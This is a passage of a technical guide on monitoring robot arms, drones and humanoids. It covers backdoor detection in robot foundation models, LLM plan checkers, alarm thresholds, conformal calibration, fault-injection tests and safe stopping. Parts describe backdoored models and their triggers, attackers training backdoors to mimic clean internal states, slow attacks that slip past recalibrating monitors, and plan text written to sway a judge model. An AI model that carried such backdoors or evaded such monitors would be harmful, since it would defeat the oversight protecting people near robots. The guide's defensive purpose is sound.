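| DropVLA | The word "carefully" and a red dot | The gripper opens | 73.6% | 0% |

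The detection rate was highest for the attack that makes the task fail, and lower for GoBA, which substitutes another goal, and DropVLA, which changes a single action. At 120 cups an hour, an alarm rate of 8.57% on clean runs would mean about 10 false alarms an hour. On a real WidowX arm running π0.5, the detector caught every triggered run and raised no false alarms.

The part that tracks changes between layers can't be fully set up until the backdoor has been active once. It chooses which pair of layers to watch by comparing normal runs with a confirmed backdoor incident on a familiar task. The incident is confirmed automatically, without a human label. Until setup is complete, the robot depends mainly on the other part, which *TMT* found to be weaker on unseen tasks for GoBA and DropVLA.

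All detectors of this type read the internal states of a model that the attacker has trained, so an attacker who knows the detector can train the backdoor to resemble normal operation. In a small test, Fu and colleagues trained two poisoned models to imitate clean internal evidence, and TrustVLA still detected all 50 triggered runs of each model. This is encouraging, but a more determined attacker could try other ways to avoid detection.

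Checking a model file's hash against the approved file's hash can't detect a backdoor that was already in the approved file, so the origin of the model and its training data also matters.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Some robots use a language model to plan the steps of a task and a VLA or conventional programs to carry them out. An attacker can also target the planner. At the IROS 2026 robotics conference, researchers from Binghamton University demonstrated a robot whose planner contained a backdoor. The monitors above might all fail to raise an alarm if the robot carried out the harmful plan skilfully.

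The plan exists as text before the arm moves, so a checker can take several seconds without adding to any stopping distance. It has to examine the steps together, because harmless steps can combine into a harmful plan. Consider three steps that an arm in a kitchen might receive:

| Step | Situation afterwards | Step checked alone | Step checked with the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the kettle off the stove | The stove is clear and off | Allowed | Allowed |
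| Put the towel on the stove | The towel is on a cold stove | Allowed | Allowed |
| Turn on the stove | The towel is on a hot stove | Allowed | Rejected |

A conventional program can catch this if someone has written a rule about stoves and towels, but writing a rule for every dangerous combination in a home isn't realistic.

PROTEA, the Binghamton group's plan checker, uses a language model to judge whether carrying out a plan would be harmful. The design addresses two difficulties. A room contains many objects, most of them irrelevant to the plan, and describing them all makes the judgement harder. The danger of a step can also depend on what earlier steps changed, as with the towel. The group compared versions built on different language models, using harmless plans and malicious ones in which some of the harmful behaviour was easy to see and some was well hidden.

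A model that judges plans can catch dangers that nobody listed, but it can also misjudge an ordinary plan. It should not be the same model as the planner, since a backdoor could then affect both the plan and the verdict. The judge also reads text that an attacker may have written, so a plan might contain a sentence meant to get the plan approved. Fixed rules against the few worst outcomes should therefore apply whatever the verdict.

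Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow it. A camera-based monitor that recognises phases of a task can compare the arm's movement with the current step of the plan and report a mismatch, such as the arm reaching for something else when it should be carrying the cup to the shelf. Comparing a model's written plan with its own actions is less dependable. In a 2026 test, such a check detected crude changes to the text almost perfectly but performed near chance against attackers who had adapted to it.

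## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the monitor

Most monitors reduce their data to a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies and catches them sooner, but it also causes more false alarms.

If a fault could hurt a person, the builder starts with the longest detection delay that the stopping distance allows and sets the threshold to meet it. The builder then reduces false alarms by improving the model or slowing the arm. If the worst outcome is a misplaced cup, the builder can start with the number of false alarms that the staff will tolerate.

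How a monitor combines its scores over time also affects the trade-off between false alarms and detection speed. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) compared several methods. Judging each step alone raised alarms on most successful runs. Summing the scores over a short window of recent steps greatly reduced false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Summing every score since the start of the run, as STAC does, detected failures much more slowly, mainly because failed runs last longer and so reach higher totals.

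A monitor can do well on any one of the three quantities and badly on another. In the same study, an older method detected failures in a chair-pushing task at the start of the run, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.50.

### False alarms per operating hour

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means little until someone says what it is a percentage of.

| 0.1% of what, on the example robot | Number per hour | False alarms per hour |
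|---|---|---|
| Joint control cycles | 3,600,000 | 3,600 |
| Sets of camera images | 108,000 | 108 |
| Action chunks, at two a second | 7,200 | 7.2 |
| Cups shelved, at 120 an hour | 120 | 0.12 |

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) recommends reporting the average time between false alarms, which is the length of a normal test divided by the number of alarms in it. At 7.2 false alarms an hour, that is one about every 8 minutes. This average also allows a fair comparison with detectors such as CUSUM, which may take one reading or fifty to reach a decision.

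Alarms should be counted by event rather than by sample. If glare from a window trips a camera check on 36 consecutive frames, the operator experiences one alarm. *INVARLLM* (2024), which studies industrial control systems, counts a continuous stretch of alarms as one false alarm if it overlaps no attack. It warns that a few isolated false alarms among millions of normal samples can make the false alarm rate look very low. But an alarm that stays on all day is a single event and overlaps every attack, so a test report should also give the total time spent in alarm.

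A short test without false alarms is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. If a monitor raises none in *T* hours, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*T* per hour, at 95% confidence. After one eight-hour shift without a false alarm, for example, the true rate could still be about three per shift. To show that the monitor averages less than one false alarm per 40-hour week, the builder needs about 120 hours of testing without any.

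### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration starts from the share of good runs that may raise an alarm and works back to the threshold. It needs only successful runs. These should not include the runs that trained the detector, because a detector usually gives lower scores to data it has learned from. For the cup task, it might go like this:

1. Choose the acceptable share *α*, here 20%.
2. Record *n* new successful runs, here nine, with the alarm switched off.
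3. Keep only the highest score from each run and sort them: 0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.29, 0.31, 0.33, 0.38, 0.44, 0.57.
4. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8.
5. Use the *k*-th lowest score, 0.44, as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a score exceeds it.

If the tenth good run resembles the first nine, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted list. It exceeds 0.44 only if it takes one of the top two places, a 20% chance. Because the method uses each run's highest score, the limit covers the whole run, and at most 20% of good runs raise any alarm. If the 20% limit applied to each chunk instead, up to 99% of good runs of a 10 s task would raise at least one alarm, assuming the scores of its 20 chunks were independent.

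A false-alarm limit of *α* requires at least 1/*α* − 1 runs, which is 19 runs for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. Published tests often use too few. Agia, for example, set the threshold for a real robot at the 95th percentile of ten runs, but even a threshold at the highest of ten scores limits false alarms only to 1 run in 11, or 9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the "+ 1" in step 4, so it calls its false-alarm level approximate.

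The limit also holds only on average over many possible calibrations, so the false-alarm rate from any one calibration can exceed it. With 19 runs and a 5% limit, the threshold is the highest score, and there is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. With 99 runs, the chance falls to about 3%. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reduces the effect of an unlucky choice of runs by setting thresholds on a random half of the normal runs and testing them on the other half. It repeats this 32 times and averages the thresholds.

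A single threshold for the whole run can be too loose at some moments. The cup task might normally score 0.10 during the reach and 0.30 while the fingers close. *Foresight* (2026) uses a threshold that changes with time:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t$$

Here *μ*<sub>t</sub> is the average score of the calibration runs at time *t*, and *σ*<sub>t</sub> measures their spread. For each run, the method finds the largest value of (*s*<sub>t</sub> − *μ*<sub>t</sub>)/*σ*<sub>t</sub>, where *s*<sub>t</sub> is the run's score. q̂ is a high percentile of those values, chosen as in the steps above. Suppose q̂ is 3, the average score is 0.10 during the reach and 0.30 at the grasp, and the spread is 0.02 and 0.05. The thresholds are then 0.16 and 0.45, so a score of 0.25 raises an alarm during the reach but not at the grasp. Römer and colleagues calculate the average and the width of the band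 from separate sets of runs. Their proof covers only runs up to a set maximum length, so a robot that pauses for a person needs a rule for the extra time, such as holding *t* fixed during the pause.

All of this depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists changes in the surroundings, operators' behaviour, wear and sensor drift as reasons why the limit does not strictly hold in use. In tests by Römer and colleagues, the settings should have limited false alarms to between 1% and 10% of successful runs, but the two versions covered by their proof raised alarms on 13% and 16%. A likely reason is that many test runs used blocks, targets or ropes that differed from those in calibration. Two of the five tasks also had only ten calibration runs.

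Calibration on successful runs doesn't limit missed failures at all. As Agia notes, a guarantee of that kind would also require failed runs.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the example robot does 200 tasks a day and fails 5% of them, so it has 10 failures and 190 good runs. The monitor raises an alarm on 15% of the good runs and catches 85% of the failures. Each day it raises 28.5 false alarms and 8.5 true ones, so only 23% of its alarms are real.

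Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% leaves 1.9 false alarms a day. If the monitor still caught 85% of failures, 82% of its alarms would be real. But raising the threshold also removes true alarms, so the builder has to measure the detection rate again at the new setting.

| Good runs that raise an alarm | Failures caught | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Failures missed a day | Alarms that are real |
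|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 28.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 23% |
| 1% | 85%, if nothing else changed | 1.9 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 1% | 40%, an illustrative drop | 1.9 | 4 | 6 | 68% |

In one comparison by Römer and colleagues, a stricter type of threshold reduced the share of successful runs that raised an alarm from 35% to 13%, but also reduced the share of failures caught from 91% to 59%.

Attacks are much rarer than dropped cups. If the robot does 200 tasks every day and someone attacks it once a year, one task in 73,000 involves an attack. A monitor that raises an alarm on 1% of good runs would produce about 730 false alarms for each attack, even if it detected every attack.

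Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for office computers, assuming a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, two-thirds of the alarms were real. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, about 2% were real, and he expected security staff to quickly learn to ignore such a system. He also mentions advice, long known in security circles, to get past burglar alarms in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists needless waste, expensive downtime and loss of trust in the detector as consequences of false alarms on a production line.

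A statistical score is a poor reason to alert someone to a possible attack. It is more useful to check for things that have few innocent explanations, such as a second publisher on a command topic or an unapproved model file. The builder can use the score to decide which recordings to keep and examine.

### Combining detectors

A robot with several detectors needs a rule for combining them. The figures in the table hold if the detectors are independent and each one raises an alarm on 5% of good runs and catches 80% of failures.

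| Rule | Good runs that raise an alarm | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 80% |
| Either of two | 9.75% | 96% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 64% |
| At least two of three | 0.7% | 90% |

Detectors are rarely independent in practice, especially if they share a sensor. Suppose two detectors use the same camera, and glare sets off both on 2% of good runs. Other causes, independent for each detector, bring each one's false alarm rate to 5%. Both then raise an alarm on about 2.1% of good runs, roughly eight times the 0.25% in the table. Both detectors can also miss the same failure, for example when an object hides the cup from the camera.

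The builder can measure the overlap in false alarms by running both detectors on the same normal logs. In 1,000 normal runs, two independent detectors, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would both raise an alarm in about 2 or 3 runs. If both raise an alarm in 21 runs, their false alarms have a common cause.

If the detectors' false alarms aren't independent, only weaker limits hold. If each detector has a conformal limit of 5%, requiring both to agree keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, as Römer and colleagues prove for their pair. If either detector can raise the alarm alone, the limits add up to 10%. A builder who wants 5% in total can calibrate each detector to 2.5%, which takes at least 39 runs.

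Römer and colleagues tested both threshold rules on the image and action checks in their detector, FIPER. The constant threshold is set from the highest score in each run. The separate thresholds are set from the scores at each step, so the paper's proof does not cover them. The figures are averages over five tasks.

| Threshold | Rule | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm | Time of alarm, as a share of the time limit |
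|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Both | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Constant | Either | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |
| Separate for each step | Both | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Separate for each step | Either | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |

The monitor in the last row raises an alarm on nearly every run. Römer and colleagues still recommend the "either" rule with the constant threshold when a failure could endanger people or damage expensive things.

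Requiring two detectors to agree makes sense only if both should react to the same event. A collision changes the joint torques and an injected command changes the list of publishers, but neither changes both, so a rule that required both alarms would miss both events. Requiring agreement also lets an attacker suppress the alarm by deceiving only one detector. If either detector can raise the alarm, an attacker who deceives one can stop the robot, but that is usually the safer outcome.

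### A test procedure

Each test needs an expected result, written down in advance. The sizes below are starting points for the example robot.

| Test | How to stage it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal logs | Replay at least 120 hours that played no part in calibration | Fewer false alarms than the agreed number |
| Sensor bias | Add 0.01, 0.03 and 0.125 radian to the shoulder encoder reading | The camera check reports at least the largest error |
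| Delay | Hold camera images back by 50 and 300 ms | The controller rejects chunks computed from the later images |
| Dropped messages | Remove 1, 5 and 20 joint commands in a row | The log shows each gap, and the arm stops at its limit |
| Joint friction | Change the friction by 1, 2 and 4 N·m | The end-of-shift check names the right joint |
| Collision | Drive the hand into a sprung force sensor at 0.1 m/s | An alarm within 10 ms |
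| New task or site | Leave it out of training and calibration | Results close to those for familiar ones |
| Loss of the monitor | Kill it, freeze it and cut its power | The arm stops within a set time |

Replaying logs is the easiest test and the best way to measure false alarms, since the data come from real work. But a replay doesn't show how the controller would respond to a fault. If someone adds 0.125 radian to an encoder reading in an old log, the reading disagrees with the command and even a crude check catches it. On a working robot, the controller would drive the arm until the reading matched the command again, so the same check could miss the error. To test this kind of fault, the builder has to insert the error before the controller reads the encoder, either in simulation or on the real arm at low speed with nobody nearby.

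Several published tools can inject faults into a robot's messages. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes a ROS 2 node that sits between two others and corrupts, delays or drops the messages that pass through it. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a tool for a racing car's software that can also multiply a value, add a constant offset or noise, or repeat an old value. Such a node adds some delay, so one run should pass every message through unchanged for comparison. The node is also an unexpected publisher, so the check on publishers should raise an alarm when it starts. The builder should add the node to the test baseline only after that alarm.

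Small and gradual faults matter more than dramatic ones for testing a monitor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) provides a toolkit with four severity levels, from mild to extreme. It inserts each fault as a burst between clean frames, so a tester can see whether the alarm starts and stops with the fault. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) presents FailBench, a simulator that distinguishes instant faults, such as a stuck joint, from gradual ones, such as rising friction or sensor drift. FailBench changes the simulated robot's physical properties instead of only adding noise to its signals, so the arm also moves as a faulty arm would. It supports only some of the listed faults so far.

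On the real arm, lowering the friction value in the monitor's model by 2 N·m has the same effect on the residual as adding 2 N·m of friction to the gearbox. This change is easy to reverse, but it tests only the monitor, not how a worn arm behaves.

The collision stand should have the stiffness that the builder assumed when calculating the time limit, and its sensor should not rely on the robot's clock. The test contacts should vary in height and direction and include a push along the outstretched arm.

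Splitting the recorded runs at random overstates how well the monitor will work on new tasks and sites, because near-copies of the test runs end up in the calibration set. If the robot has worked in four kitchens, the builder can instead calibrate on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each kitchen has been the test kitchen.

A monitor that has failed raises no alarms, just like a working monitor on a healthy robot. So that the safety controller can tell the difference, the monitor can send it a message with a rising counter every 10 ms, and the controller can stop the arm after three missing or repeated messages. The hand travels up to 3 cm in those 30 ms, before the stop signal is sent. Freezing the monitor tests whether the counter works, because a frozen program may leave its last "all clear" in memory for other programs to read.

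Tests for attacks need to assume that the attacker knows the threshold. Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who keeps the detector's total at its limit. In the earlier CUSUM example, with an allowance of 0.3 degrees and a threshold of 2 degrees, that attacker could add 2.3 degrees to a reading once and 0.3 degrees at every later check. The 2.3-degree error alone corresponds to 3.2 cm at the hand. The tester injects these values and records how far the arm moves from its proper path, then repeats this at other thresholds to plot the deviation against the time between false alarms.

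Urbina and colleagues tested alarm thresholds on a water-treatment testbed where false level readings could make a tank overflow. When the monitor used a running total, a threshold that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes prevented spills. When it tested single readings, only thresholds that caused many false alarms prevented them. They consider real operating data best for measuring false alarms and simulation best for testing attacks, because attacks can damage real equipment. In their study, hiding an attack would have required switching the pumps on and off fast enough to break them.

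### What to report

A useful result for the collision check, with invented figures, might read: "The monitor raised two false alarms in 160 operating hours, on two arms in one kitchen. It detected 57 of 60 staged contacts at 0.1 m/s, with a median delay of 8 ms and a maximum of 19 ms. All three misses were pushes along the outstretched arm." The counts let a reader judge the uncertainty. The 19 ms detection and the three misses show that this monitor does not meet a 10 ms limit.

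The report should also give:

- the detection rate for each type and size of anomaly, since an average over easy and hard faults depends on how many of each the tester chose
- the share of alarms expected to be real, with the failure rate behind it
- the largest deviation that raised no alarm
- the number, dates and conditions of the calibration runs
- the versions of the policy, the monitor and the threshold.

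Delay figures need care because many papers average the delay only over the failures that the detector caught. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector can then look fast by raising very few alarms, or by raising one immediately on every run. Römer and colleagues propose a combined measure that gives a caught failure a lower score the later the alarm comes. An alarm 30% of the way to the time limit scores 0.7, and a missed failure scores 0. The measure is useful for comparing detectors, but builders still need the separate figures because they can't calculate a stopping distance from the combined score.

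### Errors in the monitor's reference

A monitor can only be as accurate as the reference it compares the robot with. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (preprint, 14 August 2026) makes this point in a specification for an "Independent Conformance Monitor", a separate component that produces evidence of how a robot behaved. The specification has eleven requirements, each with a test that an outside party can carry out, and three mathematically derived limits.

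The monitor responds too slowly to be part of any reaction loop, so it can record a collision but can't be relied on to prevent one. It has to work alongside a safety controller.

Calibration limits the smallest deviation a check can detect, because averaging more readings reduces random error but not calibration error. If a camera locates the hand with 5 mm of random error, averaging 100 frames reduces that error to 0.5 mm. But the 1.7 cm error from the earlier example of a tilted camera is the same in every frame, so it remains in the average and would alone exceed a 5 mm tolerance.

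A reference taken while the robot is starting up can disable a check even though the record looks normal. For example, cold grease may add 2 N·m of friction in the first minutes of a shift. If the monitor stores that higher friction as normal, gearbox wear that later adds 2 N·m will match the reference once the grease is warm. The builder should take the reference after the robot has warmed up, then insert a small fault to confirm that the check reacts.

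The preprint offers no empirical validation and explains why. A builder can check the reasoning behind its limits, but nobody has yet shown that a monitor built to its eleven requirements works on a real robot.

### Drift and recalibration

Even a good threshold goes out of date as gearboxes wear, cameras shift, the robot gets heavier objects to carry, and new versions of the policy produce different internal states.

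A change in the alarm rate is a simple sign of drift. A monitor calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate should raise about 9 or 10 false alarms on a day with 190 good runs, give or take 6. Twenty alarms suggest that something has changed. A day with none probably means the check has stopped working, because that would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 days.

Automatic recalibration can hide the faults the monitor is meant to find. Suppose friction in a joint rises by 0.1 N·m a week and the monitor resets its reference every Sunday from the past week's runs. After 20 weeks the friction has risen by 2 N·m, but the monitor has never measured a change of more than 0.1 N·m. An attacker who makes changes slowly enough could avoid detection in the same way. The monitor should therefore keep its first reference permanently and raise an alarm when the total change since then passes a limit.

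If the builder recalibrates on every run, faults become part of what the monitor treats as normal. If the builder leaves out every run that raised an alarm, the healthy runs with the highest scores are lost too, so the threshold falls and false alarms increase with each recalibration. A person should review the runs that raised alarms and exclude only the faulty ones. The reviewer should identify these using evidence from outside the monitor, such as whether the robot finished the task, readings from a second sensor or an inspection of the joint.

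The right response depends on what changed:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Gradual wear | Inspect the joint first, and recalibrate only after a repair or a decision that the wear is acceptable |
| Heavier object | Add its weight to the physical model and keep the threshold |
| New policy version | Refit the monitors that read its internal states, then calibrate on new successful runs |
| New task or site | Collect successful runs there before relying on the false-alarm limit |
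| Moved or replaced sensor | Recalibrate the sensor, then check the threshold on normal runs |

Raising the collision threshold to accommodate a heavier object would be a mistake. The 1 kg bottle in the earlier example adds 7.8 N·m at the shoulder, so the threshold would have to rise from 4 to about 12 N·m. The robot would then miss collisions up to three times as strong as those it misses now, even with an empty hand.

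After a policy update, the example robot needs at least 19 good runs to support a 5% limit and at least 99 to support a 1% limit. At 200 tasks a day, 99 runs take about half a day. Until the robot has completed enough runs, the arm should move more slowly and the monitor should rely on checks that don't use the policy's internal states. The builder should replay the stored fault tests against the new threshold before using it, because recalibration can make the monitor miss faults it used to catch, such as a 2 N·m rise in friction.

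## Responding to an alarm and finding its cause

An alarm is useful only if the robot's response to it is safer than carrying on. Some alarms require the robot to stop within milliseconds, but the wrong kind of stop can drop a load, keep someone's fingers trapped or make a walking robot fall over.

### Graded responses

The example robot needs several responses of increasing severity, so that a doubtful alarm doesn't have the same effect as a runaway joint.

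| Response | What the robot does | A suitable alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record more | Saves full-rate video and carries on | One slightly high score from a learned monitor | Prevents nothing |
| Slow down | Limits the hand to 0.25 m/s | An unfamiliar image, or a person coming closer | A slow hand can still trap fingers |
| Hold position | Halts, with the motors keeping the arm still | No progress, or an empty gripper | Keeps pressing on anything it has trapped |
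| Retreat | Backs out slowly the way it came | Contact with a person or the shelf | Someone may have moved into the path |
| Hand over | Holds still and calls a person | Repeated failure at the same step | Help takes seconds or minutes to arrive |
| Stop | Halts, usually with the power off | A runaway joint, or signs of an intruder | Work ends until someone resets the robot |

False alarms disrupt work less when the response is mild. At the earlier example's rate of 7 false alarms an hour, slowing the arm for 5 s each time loses at most 1% of the robot's working time. Stopping the arm each time for a 2-minute check by an operator loses about a quarter. Slowing the arm also gives slower checks time to finish, because the hand's stopping distance shrinks from 22 cm to under 4 cm.

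Holding position is the wrong response when the arm has trapped someone. In the earlier example of fingers caught against the shelf, a robot hand that halts 4 mm after contact keeps pressing with 100 N until it moves back the same distance. The arm can reverse through its last recorded joint angles, since that path was clear a moment ago, and halt if the torque rises. It should not do this when the joint readings are suspect, because it would then follow a different path.

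Handing control to a person takes longest. *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate et al., 2020) cites studies in which people needed about 3 to 7 s to take back control of a highly automated vehicle. A robot hand moving at 1 m/s would cover 3 to 7 m in that time, so the robot has to stop its arm before calling an operator.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation also limits what a remote supervisor may do with an autonomous mobile machine. The supervisor can stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, but only while its protective devices are working and the supervisor can see its working area, directly or through cameras. The supervisor could not use this function to finish shelving the cup.

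Each response needs a check that it worked. If the main software commands the arm to slow down and the joint speeds haven't begun to fall after 50 ms, the safety controller should stop the arm. Alarms that suggest an intruder should go directly to the safety controller, because a compromised main computer may ignore a request to slow the arm.

### The three kinds of stop

Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists the three kinds of stop in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Category 2 brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the motors powered. The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

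A category 0 stop needs no working software, but it doesn't coordinate the joints. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the robot may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. Suppose the example robot's elbow is turning at 1 radian per second and its brake stops it in 0.1 s, while a coordinated stop would take 0.2 s. The elbow then turns 0.05 radian less than it would in the coordinated stop, so a hand 0.4 m from the elbow ends up 2 cm away from where it would have been. Without brakes, an unpowered joint would keep turning by inertia, as Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* points out.

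A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, but it relies on the encoders and the joint controller, either of which may have caused the alarm. The safety controller should therefore time the stop. The example robot needs 0.2 s to brake from 1 m/s, so if it is still moving after 0.3 s, the safety controller should cut the power.

After a category 2 stop, the arm can resume quickly and keeps hold of its load, but only the motors and their software keep the arm still. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine that stops this way to monitor and maintain the stop. On the example robot, the safety controller could cut the power if any joint turned more than 0.01 radian.

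| Alarm on the example robot | Stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A joint runs past its speed limit | Category 0 | The joint controller may be what failed |
| A joint's two encoders disagree | Category 0 | A controlled stop would use a reading that may be false |
| The monitor's counter stops rising | Category 1 | The arm is probably healthy but unsupervised |
| A second publisher appears on the command topic | Category 1, ordered by the safety controller | The joints work, but the next command may be false |
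| A person comes inside the separation distance | Category 2 | Work can resume when the person leaves |
| The hand touches someone while moving slowly | Category 2, then a short retreat | Brakes would lock the arm against the person |
| The fingers close on nothing | Category 2 | Nothing is broken, and the robot may try again |

### When cutting the power is dangerous

A drone that loses power 10 m up hits the ground 1.4 s later at about 14 m/s. The usual alternative to cutting power is to land immediately, but *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) warns that the drone may land somewhere unsuitable or be captured by an attacker.

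An arm holding a load can drop before its brakes grip. When the example robot's 6 kg arm is stretched out horizontally with a 1 kg bottle in its hand, gravity exerts a torque of about 31 N·m at the shoulder. If friction is negligible and the brake closes 50 ms after the power fails, the hand falls 1.6 cm. If the brake takes 100 ms, the hand falls 6.5 cm, which is enough to crush a finger on the shelf below. The gripper also needs a spring or a self-locking gear, because fingers that need power to grip would drop the bottle. Under the Machinery Regulation, no piece the machine is holding may fall when the power supply fails.

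Brakes cause a different problem if the arm has pinned someone, because they hold the arm in place when the power is off. The regulation requires the instructions to describe the means for the "immediate and gentle rescue of persons". On the example robot, one person could use a lever to release one joint's brake while a second person supports the arm.

Humanoids are the hardest case because stopping one can make it fall. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), an IEEE study group report, gives the average humanoid as 163 cm tall and 66 kg. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 m, the fall releases about 500 J, roughly fifty times the energy of a 1 kg bottle falling off a table. *Beyond the Collision*, a trade article in Machine Design, notes that such a fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

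### What the humanoid standards say so far

Most safety standards say that a stop must not introduce new hazards. Prather and Keller explain that a moving humanoid has trouble complying because it may have to take another step, recoil or swing part of its body before it is stable. Any of those movements could strike someone. They conclude that a robot that balances actively can reduce the hazards of instability but can't eliminate them.

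Standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 grade a safety function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour, which doesn't suit balance control either. That measure works for a circuit that cuts power, because the circuit either operates or doesn't. Whether a humanoid regains its balance depends on its posture, the floor and what it is carrying, and it can fall with every component working. The report recommends drawing on ISO 21448, a car industry standard for systems that can be unsafe without malfunctioning. It also says that no test method yet exists for validating a balance safety function, and it proposes some, including one that destabilises the robot and measures the impact forces and the final pose.

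ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. The draft is at the committee stage and covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a home. Novanta, a company taking part in the work, dates its start to July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* and gives a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in mid-2028. Oitzman (2025) reports a similar forecast from Prather in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*: 18 to 36 months from September 2025.

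Until then, the builder of a humanoid has to define the safe state and measure how long the robot takes to reach it. If the robot needs 1.5 s to stop walking and kneel, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 m in that time. The monitor therefore has to raise its alarm at least 1.5 s before the person reaches the robot, and the power can go off only once the robot is down.

### Who may clear an alarm

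Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine that has stopped for any reason may restart only when someone deliberately operates a control. Releasing an emergency stop button must permit a restart without causing one. However, a machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation.

The exception suits a robot that paused for a passer-by, but should not cover one that stopped for an unknown reason. Suppose a loose connector corrupts the shoulder encoder's signal whenever the arm vibrates. The arm stops, the vibration ends and the reading returns to normal. A robot that restarted itself would repeat the fault every few seconds, perhaps while someone was reaching in to free the cup. An automatic restart can also overwrite the video buffer, and it lets an intruder dismiss the alarm from software.

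| Alarm | Who clears it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A person came close and the arm paused | The robot, after the person has left | The scanner reports a clear area |
| The robot missed the cup | The robot, at most twice, then an operator | The cup is upright and within reach |
| Contact with a person or object | An operator beside the robot | Nobody is in reach, and nothing is bent |
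| Two encoders disagree | A maintenance technician | Both readings, with the arm in a known posture |
| An unknown publisher or a changed file | Security staff, not the person who made the change | The maintenance log and the approved hashes |

The reset control should connect directly to the safety controller and be placed where the user can see the whole area the arm can reach. The log should record who used the control, when and why.

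### Keeping control without the suspect sensor

An arm on a stable base can almost always stop, but a drone has to keep flying even when one of its sensors gives false readings. Choi and colleagues' 2020 method replaces those readings with calculated ones from what they call a software sensor.

The calculation uses the same kind of model as their 2018 detector and adds equations that convert the predicted state into what each sensor should read. Predicted altitude, for example, gives an air pressure for the barometer. The method then works in a loop:

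1. It filters noise out of the real reading and adds the difference from the software sensor to a running total.
2. At the end of each time window, 575 ms on one of their drones, it clears the total and resets the prediction to the real reading. It uses the window's average error to correct for steady wind in the next window.
3. If the total passes a threshold, it feeds the software sensor's value to the controller and ignores the real one. The resets stop, so false data can't leak into the prediction.
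4. When the two agree again for long enough, it switches back.

In one test, the team made a hovering drone's gyroscopes report a roll that wasn't happening. Without protection, the controller rolled the drone the other way to compensate, and it turned over and crashed. With the software sensors, it wobbled but kept hovering.

Choi and colleagues tested six vehicles, four of them simulated, and falsified the sensor readings with added code. On the real drone, the method raised processor use from 63% to 69%. In light or moderate wind, the drone stayed within 3 m of its expected position for at least 10 s, longer than the 3 to 7 s that a person needs to take over. Winds above 20 mph shortened this time considerably, and an attack on all three gyroscopes at once cut it to about 3 s.

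The method also had trouble with a slow attack. While a small rover drove in a straight line, the team fed it GPS positions with a steady error that stayed under the threshold. The method caught the attack only when the rover made a sharp turn that the attacker hadn't predicted. The software sensor then stopped the drift but couldn't undo the distance the rover had already strayed.

### A recovery policy that follows the mission's rules

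Keeping a drone in the air does not stop it from flying into a building, so SpecGuard hands control to a neural network trained to follow the mission's rules while a sensor is under attack. Dash and colleagues wrote 12 such rules in temporal logic, including keeping 5 m from obstacles and staying within 10 m of the planned route.

The network learns by trial and error in simulation, guided by a numerical reward. A reward of 1 for obeying a rule and 0 for breaking it would give no hint that a violation was near, so SpecGuard's reward falls gradually. For a deviation *f* from the route and a limit *a*, it is

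$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,k(f-a)}}$$

up to the limit and 0 beyond it. With *a* = 10 m and an illustrative *k* of 1 per metre, the reward is 0.99 at 5 m and 0.73 at 9 m. In 500 simulated missions without attacks, networks trained this way broke no rules, whereas those trained on the all-or-nothing reward had a violation rate of about 25%.

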